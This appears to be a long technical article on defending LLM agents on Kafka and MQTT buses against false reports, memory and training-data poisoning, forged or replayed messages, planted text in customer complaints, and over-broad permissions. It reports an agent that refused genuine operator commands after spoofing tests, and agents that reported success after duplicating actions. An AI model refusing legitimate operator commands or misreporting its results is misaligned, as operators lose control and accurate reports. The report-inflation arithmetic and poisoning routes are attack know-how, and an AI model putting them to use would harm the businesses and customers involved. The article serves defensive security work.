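Zhang and colleagues advise operators to compare the reports that clients sent with those the analytics software received, since a mismatch suggests tampering in transit. They also suggest watching for a single customer, key or source that supplies an outsized share of the results, such as 90% of a tool's failures. They recommend auditing changes to the scoring rules as well, because an attacker who can redefine an error code as a success can distort the results without sending any reports.

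Comparing sent and received reports can't expose a client that lies, because its false report arrives unchanged. Checking each source's share of the reports is more useful, but an attacker can spread false reports over many sources.

### How many false reports it takes

Suppose the agent advises developers against using a library once 10% of a day's reports about it are failures. The day's 1,000 genuine reports include 20 failures, so the true rate is 2%. Each false failure an attacker adds increases both the number of failures and the total number of reports, so x false failures make the rate (20 + x) / (1,000 + x). Setting this equal to 10% gives 20 + x = 100 + 0.1x, so 0.9x = 80 and x ≈ 88.9. The attacker needs 89 false failures, which make 109 failures in 1,089 reports.

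Without a limit on reports per source, all 89 reports can come from one source. That source would account for 82% of the failures, which the check on shares should catch. If the analytics software counts at most five reports from each verified source, the attacker needs 18 sources (89 / 5 = 17.8). Each supplies less than 5% of the failures, so none stands out. Whether the limit stops the attack depends on the price of a verified source. Eighteen email addresses cost almost nothing, but 18 paying company accounts may cost more than the attack is worth.

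The cap also discards most of what the heaviest honest users report, and they may be the first to run into a real fault. Losing those reports shrinks the window, which makes it easier to tip. In the table's third row, one automated build system sent half of the genuine reports, and the cap reduces its 500 to five.

| Situation | Genuine reports counted | Genuine failures | False failures needed | Sources needed at five each |
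|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000 | 20 | 89 | 18 |
| Library already having problems | 1,000 | 80 | 23 | 5 |
| Half the reports came from one build system | 505 | 10 | 45 | 9 |
| Quiet night | 100 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

An attacker who can choose when to attack therefore needs far fewer than 18 sources. The operator could require at least 500 counted reports before the agent acts, which would prevent the attack on a quiet night but delay the response to real faults in rarely used libraries.

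Promoting the malicious library is even easier. If it is new and has no genuine reports, 20 false success reports from four sources give it a 100% success rate, compared with 98% for its established rival. Hiding a real fault is harder. If 150 of 1,000 genuine reports are failures, the attacker needs 501 false success reports, and therefore 101 sources, to bring the failure rate below 10%.

The cap fails if the sources are not really separate, for example when one compromised program reports on behalf of hundreds of accounts. It also fails if a client can put someone else's name on a report, which depends on how the bus checks senders.

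### After the message expires

Once the retention period ends, the broker deletes the false reports, but the agent may already have noted in its long-term memory that the library often fails. That note has no expiry date, and nobody can check it against the deleted messages. Yan and colleagues tested something similar by adding invented trades to the files where trading agents keep their positions between sessions. The tool-choosing agent's return fell from 7.8% to 1.9%.

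Training a later model on the stream makes the falsehood even harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on data from a source that an attacker has compromised, then deploys it without human review. The false examples become part of the model's weights, so the operator has no single entry to delete and has to retrain without them or go back to an older model. Either way, the operator needs to know which messages went into training. Storing the topic and offset of each source message beside every note and training example would let the operator trace them. While the topic still holds the messages, the operator can also replay it without the false ones and rebuild the memory.

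Tracing helps after somebody discovers the falsehood. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes TMA-NM, a system meant to stop a poisoned memory from causing harm before then. It labels each memory with its origin when the agent stores it, and the label determines how the agent may use that memory. Content from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can only inform one, and outside content cannot authorize any.

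The label carries over to anything the agent derives from the content. If the agent summarizes a web page or passes it through a trusted tool, the result still counts as outside content. This matters because paraphrasing removes most of what a filter or a human reviewer could recognize.

When the agent attempts a consequential action, such as a payment, a program outside the model checks where the deciding value, such as the payee, came from. If the payee came from outside content, the program allows the payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm that payee or the user approves that exact payment with a single-use authorization. A tamper-evident log records each decision.

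Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to prove that outside content can't trigger a consequential action in any other way. The check covered all 3,270 states of a small version with three memory slots and up to two sessions. For larger versions, he combined a further machine check with an argument by hand. When he turned off labelling at storage, the checker found a sequence of steps that broke the rule.

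Louck also tested eight models. Without a defence, the agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised the content's origin. TMA-NM reduced both rates to zero. A defence that judged memories by their content stopped the direct attacks but none of the disguised ones. TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. Other legitimate actions needed the user's approval, and Louck didn't measure how often that would happen in practice.

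The guarantee depends on correct labels, which are easy to get wrong on an event bus. The shop's web server logs in to the broker with a valid identity, so an operator might label everything in customer-messages as coming from a trusted tool, even though strangers wrote the text. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, not its answers. In the library scenario, TMA-NM could stop the agent from installing the malicious library, but not from recommending it to a developer, who might then install it.

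### Choosing a check

Range checks reject implausible values. They take little computation, and one would have flagged Microsoft's 61% fall in a day. But an attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. In *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a paper on medical devices, the attacker forges patients' readings to stay below the alarm threshold, so staff don't learn that a patient is in danger. Such readings may travel over a messaging protocol such as MQTT. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to electricity demand, with a false offset of 600 megawatts. That is about 1.5 times the agent's usual forecasting error, and a much larger offset would trip a threshold. Replaying old readings also gets past range checks, as *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes for pedestrian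 counters, because yesterday's counts are all plausible.

If a system of record exists, meaning a database that the organization treats as authoritative, comparing the claim with it is a stronger check. The payment provider's list of charges shows whether the shop charged a customer twice, however convincing the complaint is. Ordinary code should make the comparison, because models do it unreliably. GPT-4o was never fooled by a fake panel of stock indicators that contradicted the real ones in its input, but GPT-5 was fooled 60% of the time. In *DURA-CPS* (2025), a language model controlling a simulated car consistently reacted to a forged obstacle, often by braking, even though the visual input contradicted it. The record must also be out of the attacker's reach. In the most damaging test by Yan and colleagues, the attacker had falsified the account data itself. A library's failure rate may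 have no such record, but the operator can create one by running the library's tests in an isolated environment.

Independent sources can substitute for a record, but counting sources is not enough. Fake reports of agreement among several sources changed the trading agent's decision 62% of the time. Louck tested attacks that compromised two trusted sources dependent on the same provider. A rule requiring two confirmations let 67% of the attacks through, but none got through when the rule counted the pair as one source. An attacker who compromised two sources separately could still defeat this second rule, until Louck raised the requirement to three. Wang and Saxena consider agreement between separate news feeds a promising defence but haven't tested it. In their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, they found none that both verified where news came from and compared it with other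 outlets.

Delay gives the other checks time to work, but the harm from waiting depends on the task. In April 2013 hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes. Waiting for a second outlet to confirm the report would have protected a trader, but a trader who always waited would lose money when such news was true, because the advantage of trading on it fades within seconds or minutes. The shop can wait, since few honest customers would mind a day's delay in a refund. But if nobody compares the request with the payment record during that day, the attacker still gets the money.

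## Checking who sent a message and whether it is a repeat

A limit of five reports per source helps only if one source can't report under another's name, and event buses do little to prevent that. The broker authenticates connections but not individual messages. When the triage agent reads the web server's message an hour later, it connects only to the broker, so its only information about the sender is what the broker passes on.

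### What a consumer can learn about the writer

Kafka's broker uses the writer's identity to apply permission rules but doesn't pass that identity to the reader. Apache Kafka's *Class ConsumerRecord&lt;K,V&gt;* lists what a consumer's code receives with each message: the topic, partition, offset, timestamp, key, payload and headers, plus a few technical values such as sizes. A header may contain a sender's name, but the producer fills it in and can write any name there. In Apache Kafka's *KAFKA 5594*, a user asked whether Kafka could add the authenticated user as a header, and the issue tracker lists the request as an open wish. An operator can put a gateway in front of the broker, such as one Kong sells that can change a message's headers according to the identity that logged in, but readers then have to trust the gateway.

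MQTT, a lightweight publish/subscribe protocol that the standards body OASIS maintains and many household devices use, has the same limit. According to oneM2M's *Security*, part of a standard for connected devices, the MQTT server authenticates each client as it connects, and clients rely on the server instead of authenticating one another directly. An authorization scheme from the RFC Editor likewise relies on TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages, between clients and the server. The security chapter of MQTT 5.0, which Solace's *Security* reproduces, describes how a client can use TLS certificates to check that it has reached the right server, but the whole chapter is only advice.

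A topic can indirectly identify who wrote a message. In oneM2M's scheme, the topic's name indicates who sent the message and who should receive it, which is good evidence as long as the server lets nobody else write to that topic. Likewise, in Kafka, if only the web server may write to customer-messages, every message there came from the web server, though the reader still has to trust the broker and doesn't know which customer typed the text. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* lists relying on transport encryption alone as a common mistake, because readers can't use it to verify messages that have been sitting in a queue or on an event bus.

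### Spoofing tests on a home network

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, tested what an attacker can do on a home-automation system that they use daily. Its three agents run on a Mac mini, a small Intel computer and an Android phone. They coordinate through one MQTT broker and control lights, switches and other devices. Every message has an envelope with the sender's name, a message type, a timestamp and a correlation identifier.

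The researchers audited 100 ordinary commands of five kinds, and every one had complete metadata. They then sent messages as an attacker would. The broker accepted a command with no sender and a command under another agent's name. It also accepted a copy of an earlier command, which the system carried out again, and a command published directly to a safety-critical topic, which bypassed the agents' logic.

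These results are unsurprising, because an MQTT broker doesn't compare a name inside the payload with the identity that logged in, and the researchers hadn't added signing or topic permissions. They tested a default installation, so the results don't show how hard a well-configured one is to fool. The broker also wasn't reachable from the public internet, so an attacker would need stolen credentials, a stolen device or a compromised agent. Still, the records of the 100 ordinary commands were complete only because every agent was cooperating, and anyone who had looked only at those commands would have wrongly thought the records trustworthy.

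A forged command takes effect quickly. Over 150 trials, the home-automation software confirmed that a device had changed state an average of 117 milliseconds after an agent published the command. MQTT accounted for 36 of those milliseconds. Zhan and colleagues point out that a door lock takes about 500 milliseconds to move, which gives a monitoring program time to intervene. No person could react that fast, though, and a solid-state relay switches in under 5 milliseconds.

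An attacker who can cut an agent's network connection can also create a gap in monitoring. When the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, its agent was out of contact for 35.7 seconds before it reconnected through a USB cable. During that time it couldn't receive commands or publish its log, so nobody could see what it did. Almost all of the delay came from the phone's network and VPN software, and reconnecting to the broker took only about 9 milliseconds. A normal phone would switch to a mobile network, probably faster, and the researchers treat their figure as an upper bound.

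After the spoofing tests, the coordinating agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, began to treat all MQTT traffic as potentially hostile and refused genuine commands from its operator. The researchers had to reassure it through Telegram, a separate messaging app. This happened only once and was unplanned, so there is no rate to report, but it means an attacker can disable an agent with forgeries that the agent recognizes. The agent's suspicion was reasonable because it had no way to tell a real command from a forged one.

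OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes attacks of this kind in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, as entry seven, "Insecure inter-agent communication" (ASI07). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes it as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages between agents, made possible by weak authentication or integrity checks, and a summary by Palo Alto Networks adds replay. In the shop, the entry fits ticket-summaries, where one agent writes to another, better than customer-messages, where strangers write. The announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, presents the list as a response to real incidents and names an incident for six of the ten entries. ASI07 is not among the six, so public evidence of such attacks outside laboratories seems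 thin.

### Signing the message

With a digital signature, the reader can check the message itself. The producer uses a private key to compute a short value, the signature, from the message's bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made from exactly those bytes with that private key. The signature travels with the message, so the check works however long the message has been in the topic. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested verification on 900 one-byte changes to signed messages and 600 signatures made with the wrong agent's key, and it rejected all of them.

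A signature protects only the fields it covers, so leaving one out gives the attacker something to change.

| Field | What an attacker could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|
| Sender | Put another agent's name on a genuine message |
| Topic | Copy a refund request from a test topic to the live one |
| Time | Make an old message look new |
| Unique identifier | Give a copy a new identifier, so that it doesn't look like a repeat |
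| Payload | Change the amount or the account |

On Kafka, the signed time has to be a separate field that the producer fills in, because a topic's settings may make the broker replace the message's own timestamp. The producer can't sign the offset, because the broker assigns it after receiving the message.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) specifies a complete protocol for these checks. In its example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. Each message carries a signature that covers every other field, including the sender, the time, a single-use random number (a nonce) and the request. The message names the receiving agent where a bus message would name the topic. Agents never hold keys. A separate signing service confirms which agent is asking and fills in the time and the nonce, so a manipulated agent can't backdate a message or sign as another agent.

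The receiver's verification program first checks that the message has the right structure. It then looks up the sender's public key in a list it already holds, because a key that arrived with the message would not prove who sent it, and verifies the signature. Next it checks the request's fields against their schema, confirms that the message is meant for this receiver, and checks that it has not seen the nonce before. It checks permissions and supporting evidence last. Checking the receiver before the nonce prevents a message meant for another receiver from using up a nonce. The whole procedure takes about a millisecond.

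To catch repeats, the program stores up to 4,096 nonces per sender. When that storage is full, it deletes the nonce that arrived first and then rejects anything the sender signed at or before the timestamp of that nonce's message. By default, it also rejects messages more than 300 seconds old, and after a restart it rejects everything signed before the restart.

These rules work well for two agents in conversation but poorly for an event bus. A 300-second limit would tolerate the phone's 35.7-second blackout, but an agent that catches up on a weekend's complaints on Monday would refuse nearly all of them. The protocol lets an operator switch off the time limit, but this also disables the restart rule. Protection then depends on a list of nonces that survives crashes and that all copies of the consumer share. Ghosh's implementation keeps a separate list in each process, so an operator who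 runs several copies must send each sender's messages to a single copy.

The check can run at a shared gateway or at each reader. In *LLM-X* (2026), a message exchange for personal agents, a gateway checks each sender's access token and the message's schema before delivering anything. *CoordX Types* (2026) contrasts this with its own design, in which every party checks the signature on every entry. A gateway is much easier to run because agents don't need one another's public keys, but readers have to trust it, and every message must pass through it. An HMAC, a signature created and checked with one shared secret, is also easier to set up than public keys, but any reader who can check one can also forge one.

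Wherever the check runs, code should do it before the model sees the text. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a program that drops every record in an agent's memory with a missing or wrong signature, so forged records never enter the model's input. The same check might have prevented the agent's quarrel with its operator, because the agent would never have read the forgeries. The check has to cover every channel, though, because if only memory records need signatures, an attacker can still put the same text in a fake tool result.

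### A valid signature on a false complaint

If the web server signs each complaint it publishes, the signature proves that the server published those exact words under that identifier. If customers log in, the server can add the account number so the reader knows which account sent the complaint. The signature will still verify even if the customer is lying about the double charge or the text contains a forged note from the billing department.

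Ghosh tested message checks on 926 messages from real software runs. Of these, 712 were false, such as a claim that tests had passed when they had failed, or that a person had approved a refund when nobody had. A receiver that checked only the signature caught little besides forged signatures and accepted 643 of the false messages, or 90.3%. That percentage depends on the mixture of false messages Ghosh chose, so it isn't an estimate for real traffic. The full protocol, which also requires evidence for each claim, accepted 10 of the false messages. In all 10, the evidence was genuine but out of date, such as a test run that passed before somebody changed the code.

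Signing can also lend authority to text that was already corrupt. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, one agent turned a user's request into a list of requirements, code signed the list, and other agents acted on it. When an intermediary altered the list on the way, Qwen3-8B broke the altered requirement in 79% of runs with the unsigned version and in none with the signed version. The system refused to act in nearly all of the signed runs, so an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work. The researchers then planted one adversarial line before the signing step. With signed lists, the share of runs that ended in a decision breaking the user's requirements rose from 15% to 38% for Qwen3-8B, from 11% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 17% to 97% for gemma-4-12b. In all of these cases, the list was corrupt before the code signed it. All three models are small, and a stronger one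 might copy requirements more faithfully, but the signature still would not reveal its mistakes.

A set of checks on the list before signing blocked all of these injected decisions, but it also refused 46%, 11% and 22% of harmless requests to the three models. The researchers derived the checks' word lists from the same fixed attack templates, so even with these refusals, blocking every injected decision is a best-case result.

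### Redelivery, replay and rereading

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes replay attacks as capturing valid messages and sending them again, which can make a system repeat an action. The attacker doesn't need the sender's key, because the copied signature is still valid. Buses also repeat messages when there is no attacker, and any repeat can lead the shop to issue a second refund.

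| Repeat | Who causes it | How the shop pays twice |
|---|---|---|
| Redelivery | Nobody; a crash or a lost acknowledgement | The payment service pays, crashes before saving its offset, and its replacement reads the same request |
| Malicious replay | An attacker who can write to refund-requests | The attacker publishes a copy of an old request, and the payment service treats it as new |
| Rereading | An engineer who rewinds a consumer | The refund agent reads last month's summaries again and publishes a new request for each |

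If the payment service remembers the identifiers of the messages it has processed, it can refuse a redelivered or copied request. This check misses duplicates that arise when the refund agent reads the same summary twice, because the agent writes a second request with its own identifier, time and valid signature. The same thing happens if the broker delivers the summary twice or an attacker copies it. Comparing the text of the requests isn't reliable either, because the model may word the second one differently.

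Having the agent refuse every repeated message isn't a good solution. A bus redelivers messages to avoid losing them after a crash, and an engineer may have good reasons to reread a month of complaints, such as testing a new model. The shop wants to allow these repeats without making the same payment twice.

### An identifier for the refund

The payment service therefore needs an identifier for the refund rather than the message, called an idempotency key. A service that supports such keys carries out an operation once per key and answers any repeat with the original result. For the double charge, ordinary code can build the key from the number of the disputed charge, such as refund-of-charge-5512. The key stays the same no matter how often the agent reads the complaint or how it words the request.

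When a request arrives, the payment service tries to insert the key into a database table that allows each key only once. If the key is already there with a completed refund, the service returns the earlier result without paying again. If the key is new, the service calls the payment provider and passes along the same key. If the service crashes before recording the provider's answer, its replacement finds the unfinished entry and calls again with the same key, and the provider recognizes the repeat. A shop that allows several partial refunds on one charge needs a different key for each refund, and should refuse any request that would bring the total above the original charge.

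The model shouldn't invent the key used to detect repeats. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), code computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the payload and the time rounded to an interval. This protects against a quick retry of an identical call, but it is too fragile for refunds, because a reworded reason, a second agent or a retry the next day would produce a new key.

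In 25,930 test runs across nine models, Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat actions such as charges, emails and deployments. When a call succeeded but its confirmation was lost, leading models told to act exactly once checked what had happened and repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They repeated it in 56% of runs when the original request was merely slow. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs.

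Better judgement can't always prevent duplicates when a request is slow. Suppose a refund call times out, and the agent looks up the refund and finds nothing. Either the request never arrived or it is still on its way, and the agent can't tell which. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually send the request again, and if the original then arrives, the customer gets two refunds. Li proves that no policy based on checking alone avoids this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Letting agents attach an idempotency key to every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action, so operators can't rely on them to notice.

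*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents, requires an idempotency key for checkout operations in its ordinary web interface but makes the key optional in its MCP version. An agent using the MCP version can therefore send a valid checkout request without a key, and the seller then has no safe way to tell whether it is a repeat.

Keys also expire. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, calculates how old a message can be when a payment program processes it for the second time. In one example, the program saves its position every minute, may stay down for 45 minutes, takes 30 seconds to restart, and may then need as long as the outage lasted to clear its backlog. The total is about 1 + 45.5 + 45.5 = 92 minutes, well within the 24 hours that the example's provider stores a key. A provider that stores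 keys for less than this total treats the repeat as a new payment. Sharma ran 16 failure scenarios on a real Kafka broker, killing the payment program midway, with a stand-in provider that deleted keys on a timer. All 16 ended as predicted, and there was no second charge when the provider never deleted keys. Testers can easily miss the problem, because a simulated five-minute outage exposed only 15% of these defects and exposing all of them took 12 hours.

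If an engineer rewinds the refund agent by a month, far past the 24 hours for which the provider keeps keys, only the shop's own table can stop the refunds from going out again. The table has to keep each key for longer than messages remain in any upstream topic or in any backup that somebody might restore.

### What a summary leaves out

If the triage agent signs its summary of the complaint, the signature proves that the triage agent wrote the summary. But even when every check on the bus works correctly, the refund agent cannot tell that the phrase "verified by billing" came from whoever filled in a public form.

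Summaries also lose information by accident. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B pass requirements between agents as plain text, with no attacker, and the final decision broke at least one of the user's requirements in 62.5% of 48 runs. This rose to 75% when a model compressed the text to 120 words along the way.

A provenance record attached to the summary can restore the missing information. It should list the topic, partition, offset and identifier of every message the agent read while writing, not only those it mentions, because any of them may have influenced the wording. For each message, it should state who wrote it and how their identity was verified, if it was. "Anonymous web form", "customer 42, logged in" and "order system, signature valid" justify very different levels of trust, and a later program can use these labels to restrict what the agent may do. The record should also give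 the agent's name, its model version and the time. Ordinary code has to write the record, because the planted sentence could otherwise lead the model to cite a more trusted source.

Quotation also helps. In the design that Chen and colleagues tested, the agent had to support each requirement with a word-for-word quote, and code discarded any item whose quote didn't appear in the original request. This stops a model from inventing a requirement. An attacker's own words would still pass the check, but if the shop's record puts "verified by billing" in quotation marks and names the form as the source, a person or model reading it has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

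Ghosh counts a claim as proven only if a party other than the agent recorded the event in a log that the agent can't write to, so a reference to the source isn't enough. In the tests, all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report were classed as unproven. A record of approval isn't enough either, because agents choose the names of their own actions. An agent could call a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", have a person approve it, and then present that approval as permission for a refund. The receiver therefore needs linked records of the person's approval, the question the person was answering, and the action the question was about. For the shop, "verified by billing" should count only if the billing system itself made an entry, which the refund agent can look for without reading the complaint.

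References to offsets stop working when the retention period ends. A hash of each source message, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, lets someone confirm later that a saved copy matches the original, but the text can't be recovered from it. If a topic keeps messages for 30 days and a customer disputes a refund after three months, the shop can trace the decision only if it has kept the complaint somewhere else.

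## Permissions to read and write topics

An operator who reviews the shop's permissions one at a time will miss the path from the complaint form to refund-requests, because the path depends on a combination of permissions.

### The shop's access control list

Each rule in a Kafka access control list allows or denies one identity an operation on a resource, and can be limited to certain network addresses. Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs* describes three ways to specify the resource: an exact name, a prefix that matches every name beginning with it, or an asterisk that matches every name. When permission checks are on, only administrators with "super user" status can use a topic that no rule covers, unless a setting opens such topics to everyone.

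The table below shows what the shop's rules might look like. It includes a new topic, order-notes, where the triage agent leaves remarks for warehouse staff, for example about a damaged parcel.

| Identity | Operation | Topics | Name pattern | Consumer group it may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Write | customer-messages | exact | |
| Triage agent | Read | customer-messages | exact | triage |
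| Triage agent | Write | ticket-summaries | exact | |
| Triage agent | Write | names starting with "order" | prefix | |
| Order system | Write | orders | exact | |
| Refund agent | Read | ticket-summaries, orders | exact | refunds |
| Refund agent | Write | refund-requests | exact | |
| Payment service | Read | refund-requests | exact | payments |

A consumer group is a set of consumers that divide a topic's messages among themselves and share a saved offset. Kafka requires read permission on the group as well as the topic. Read permission on the group lets a program join it and change its saved offset. A second program with the refund agent's read permissions could therefore receive some of the summaries instead of the agent, or save an earlier offset so that the agent rereads old ones.

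The prefix rule gives the triage agent too much access. A colleague wanted the agent to write to order-notes, but used the prefix "order", which also lets it write to orders, the topic that the refund agent uses to check a customer's story. An administrator could easily miss this, because listing the rules for orders shows only those written for that exact name unless the administrator adds an option to search for every matching pattern. If the colleague used Kafka's shortcut for setting up a producer, the triage agent can also create new topics whose names start with "order".

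Kafka has no permissions for anything smaller than a topic. The triage agent can read every complaint or none, and the refund agent sees the customer's address in the orders topic even if it needs only the charge and the amount. An operator can split a topic into several or encrypt some of its fields, but other software has to enforce any finer rule about who sees which record.

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommend putting that software between the data and the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarizes their advice to limit each query to what the user may see and filter the results before they reach the model. Telling the agent to show users only their own records isn't enough, because someone may get it to ignore the instruction. The shop can follow this advice by removing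 the refund agent's direct access to orders. Ordinary code would read the topic, keep the orders in a database, and give the agent only those belonging to the account that sent the complaint. That code has to take the account number from the customer's login, not from the complaint. This design would also keep text that an attacker typed into their own delivery note from reaching the model while it handled another customer's refund.

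### Stream processors and agent connectors

An access control list restricts identities, so an agent's permissions depend on which identity it runs under. In Confluent's service, an agent that runs inside a Flink SQL statement has that statement's permissions. According to Confluent's *Grant Role-Based Access in Flink SQL*, the Flink roles control only who may use computing capacity. The account's Kafka permissions determine which data a statement can reach, including data in other environments (separate workspaces within one company).

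Confluent recommends running long-lived statements under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, so that the statements don't stop when an employee leaves. This is sensible, but the agent also keeps its permissions after the person who understood them has left. Confluent's example commands give the service account administrator rights over a whole environment and allow a user to run statements as that account. A developer who copies those commands for the triage agent makes it an administrator of every topic in the environment.

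Streaming agents can also reach outside services, and the access control list doesn't cover those calls. Confluent has developers store an API key for the service and list the tools the agent may use. If the outside service has its own access to the bus, the agent may be able to use that service to affect a topic the agent can't write to directly.

Connectors that link AI assistants to Kafka differ in what they allow. Confluent's managed servers don't accept API keys limited to a single cluster, so an operator has to restrict the account behind the key instead. Confluent's *Build with the Open-Source MCP Server* describes an open-source version that can publish messages and create and delete topics. Redpanda's *Kafka Managed MCP Server* describes a connector that logs in to Kafka with one configured credential, so all agents presumably write to the broker under the same identity. The server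 described in Google Cloud's *Use the Managed Service for Apache Kafka remote MCP server* can manage access control lists, so an agent whose account has enough rights could change the rules meant to restrict it.

### Every topic an outsider can influence

When a false complaint leads to a refund, the refund agent is the confused deputy, because it has used its own permission on the customer's behalf. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes who can send messages to whom, who can authorize an action, and who can request it. The shop has merged the last two because its payment service carries out every request it receives, so permission to write to refund-requests is also permission to pay out money.

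An operator can find such paths from the access control list alone. Topic A can influence topic B if some agent may read A and write B, or if a chain of such links connects them. To find every topic an outsider can influence, the operator lists the topics that carry outsiders' text, adds every topic that may be written by an agent that may read one already on the list, and repeats the second step until the list stops growing.

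For the shop, the list starts with customer-messages. The triage agent reads it and may write to ticket-summaries, order-notes and, because of the prefix mistake, orders. The refund agent reads ticket-summaries and orders and may write to refund-requests. The payment service reads refund-requests but writes to no topic, so the calculation stops with all five topics on the list.

| Change to the permissions | Topics an outsider can still influence |
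|---|---|
| None | customer-messages, ticket-summaries, order-notes, orders, refund-requests |
| Triage agent can no longer write to ticket-summaries | customer-messages, order-notes, orders, refund-requests |
| Prefix rule replaced by one for order-notes only | customer-messages, ticket-summaries, order-notes, refund-requests |
| Both | customer-messages, order-notes |

If the triage agent is only stopped from writing summaries, the outsider can still reach refund-requests through orders. Correcting only the prefix rule leaves the route through the summaries open, but it improves security a great deal. With the mistake in place, a hijacked triage agent could publish a false second charge to orders, and the refund agent would find it when checking the complaint. After the correction, orders is independent evidence again. Making both changes closes both routes, but a person would then have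 to pass complaints to the refund agent.

If the payment service refused any request without a matching double charge in the orders topic, an outsider could still influence refund-requests but couldn't get a false refund without also influencing orders. The reachability calculation misses this improvement because, as *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) points out, ordinary reachability can't represent a step that needs several things together.

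The calculation also overcounts because it treats every permission as usable, although the triage agent can write to orders only if its publishing tool lets the model choose the topic. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation only as a cautious first screen, because the links in a chain may involve unrelated data. *FAVA* (2026) checks a particular run more precisely. It builds a graph of what an agent has read and what it proposes to do, then uses a solver to check whether data with a label such as "secret" could reach a forbidden destination. But an operator can check the access control list before any agent runs, and the list includes paths that nobody has used yet.

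The links the calculation leaves out are more worrying. Two agents that share a database or long-term memory can influence each other without using a topic, and an agent can also influence others through outside tools that feed data back onto the bus. The operator should add each of these links to the calculation as if it were a topic. The operator should also include conventional programs that copy text from one topic to another, since they can pass on a planted sentence just as an agent can.

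### Whose permissions the agent uses

The simplest arrangement is for all the shop's agents to share one service account. That account needs every permission that any of them needs, so a hijacked triage agent could write to refund-requests itself if its tool let it choose the topic. Suppose a planted text misleads the triage agent one time in ten, and the resulting summary misleads the refund agent one time in five. The attack would then succeed once in 50 tries with separate accounts, but once in ten with a shared account. A shared account would also make an investigation harder, because the broker would attribute both agents' messages to the same identity.

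Giving each agent its own identity fixes both problems and takes little effort, so every operator should do at least that. But the refund agent can still request a refund on any customer's order, because its permissions don't depend on whose complaint it is handling.

Delegated authority addresses this. When customer 42 complains, the system issues a token, a signed statement that lets its holder request refunds on customer 42's charges and do nothing else. In the Black Hat talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) recommended tying the user's authorization to the model's tool calls in backend code and never putting it in the model's context, where planted text could interfere with it. A customer who hasn't logged in has no authority to delegate, so the shop should send anonymous complaints to a person.

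Delegation is harder when a request passes through several agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a common failure in which one agent summarizes the user's request, a second works from the summary, and the final tool call carries a credential that identifies the software but not the user. *MasDrift* (2026) is a benchmark for cases where the user's limits are lost in such handoffs without any attacker. An agent fails if it treats finished preparation as permission to act. For example, a customer might ask a shop to check for a double charge but not to refund it yet, because a dispute with their bank is pending. A summary that mentions only the double charge would lead the refund agent to break the customer's instruction.

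*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes that a chain of agents may do only what every agent in it may do. This rule works well when an agent hands part of its own job to a helper. In the shop, it would block all refunds because the triage agent may not request them, and giving the triage agent that permission would make the shop less safe. The shop should instead allow a refund only when both the refund agent and the customer have permission for it.

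An agent may also hold several customers' tokens at once, because consumers often take messages in batches. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) requires each request to rely on one specific chain of delegation and forbids combining unrelated chains to gain permissions. Without this rule, text planted in customer 43's complaint could lead the agent to use customer 42's token.

### A test of delegated tokens

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes and ask what the agent can still do. They consider four attacks: tricking an agent into misusing its own permissions, stealing and reusing a token, gaining extra permissions through injected text, and compromising a helper agent that has more access than its task needs.

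Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents and the MCP authorization standard. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, the three frameworks had no protection against any of the attacks. MCP partly protects against stolen tokens, since each token works with only one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions as one agent delegates to another. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add these controls themselves. Many apparently don't. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without any authentication.

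Their own solution is a permission service of about 160 lines of Python. They call it a broker, although it carries no messages. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the service issues a new short-lived token that covers only the delegated task and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the service, which checks the token without consulting a model. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised helper that inherited a broad credential could perform all 8,100, compared with an average of 1.5 when the service was used. The service also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, and a check took about 2.6 microseconds.

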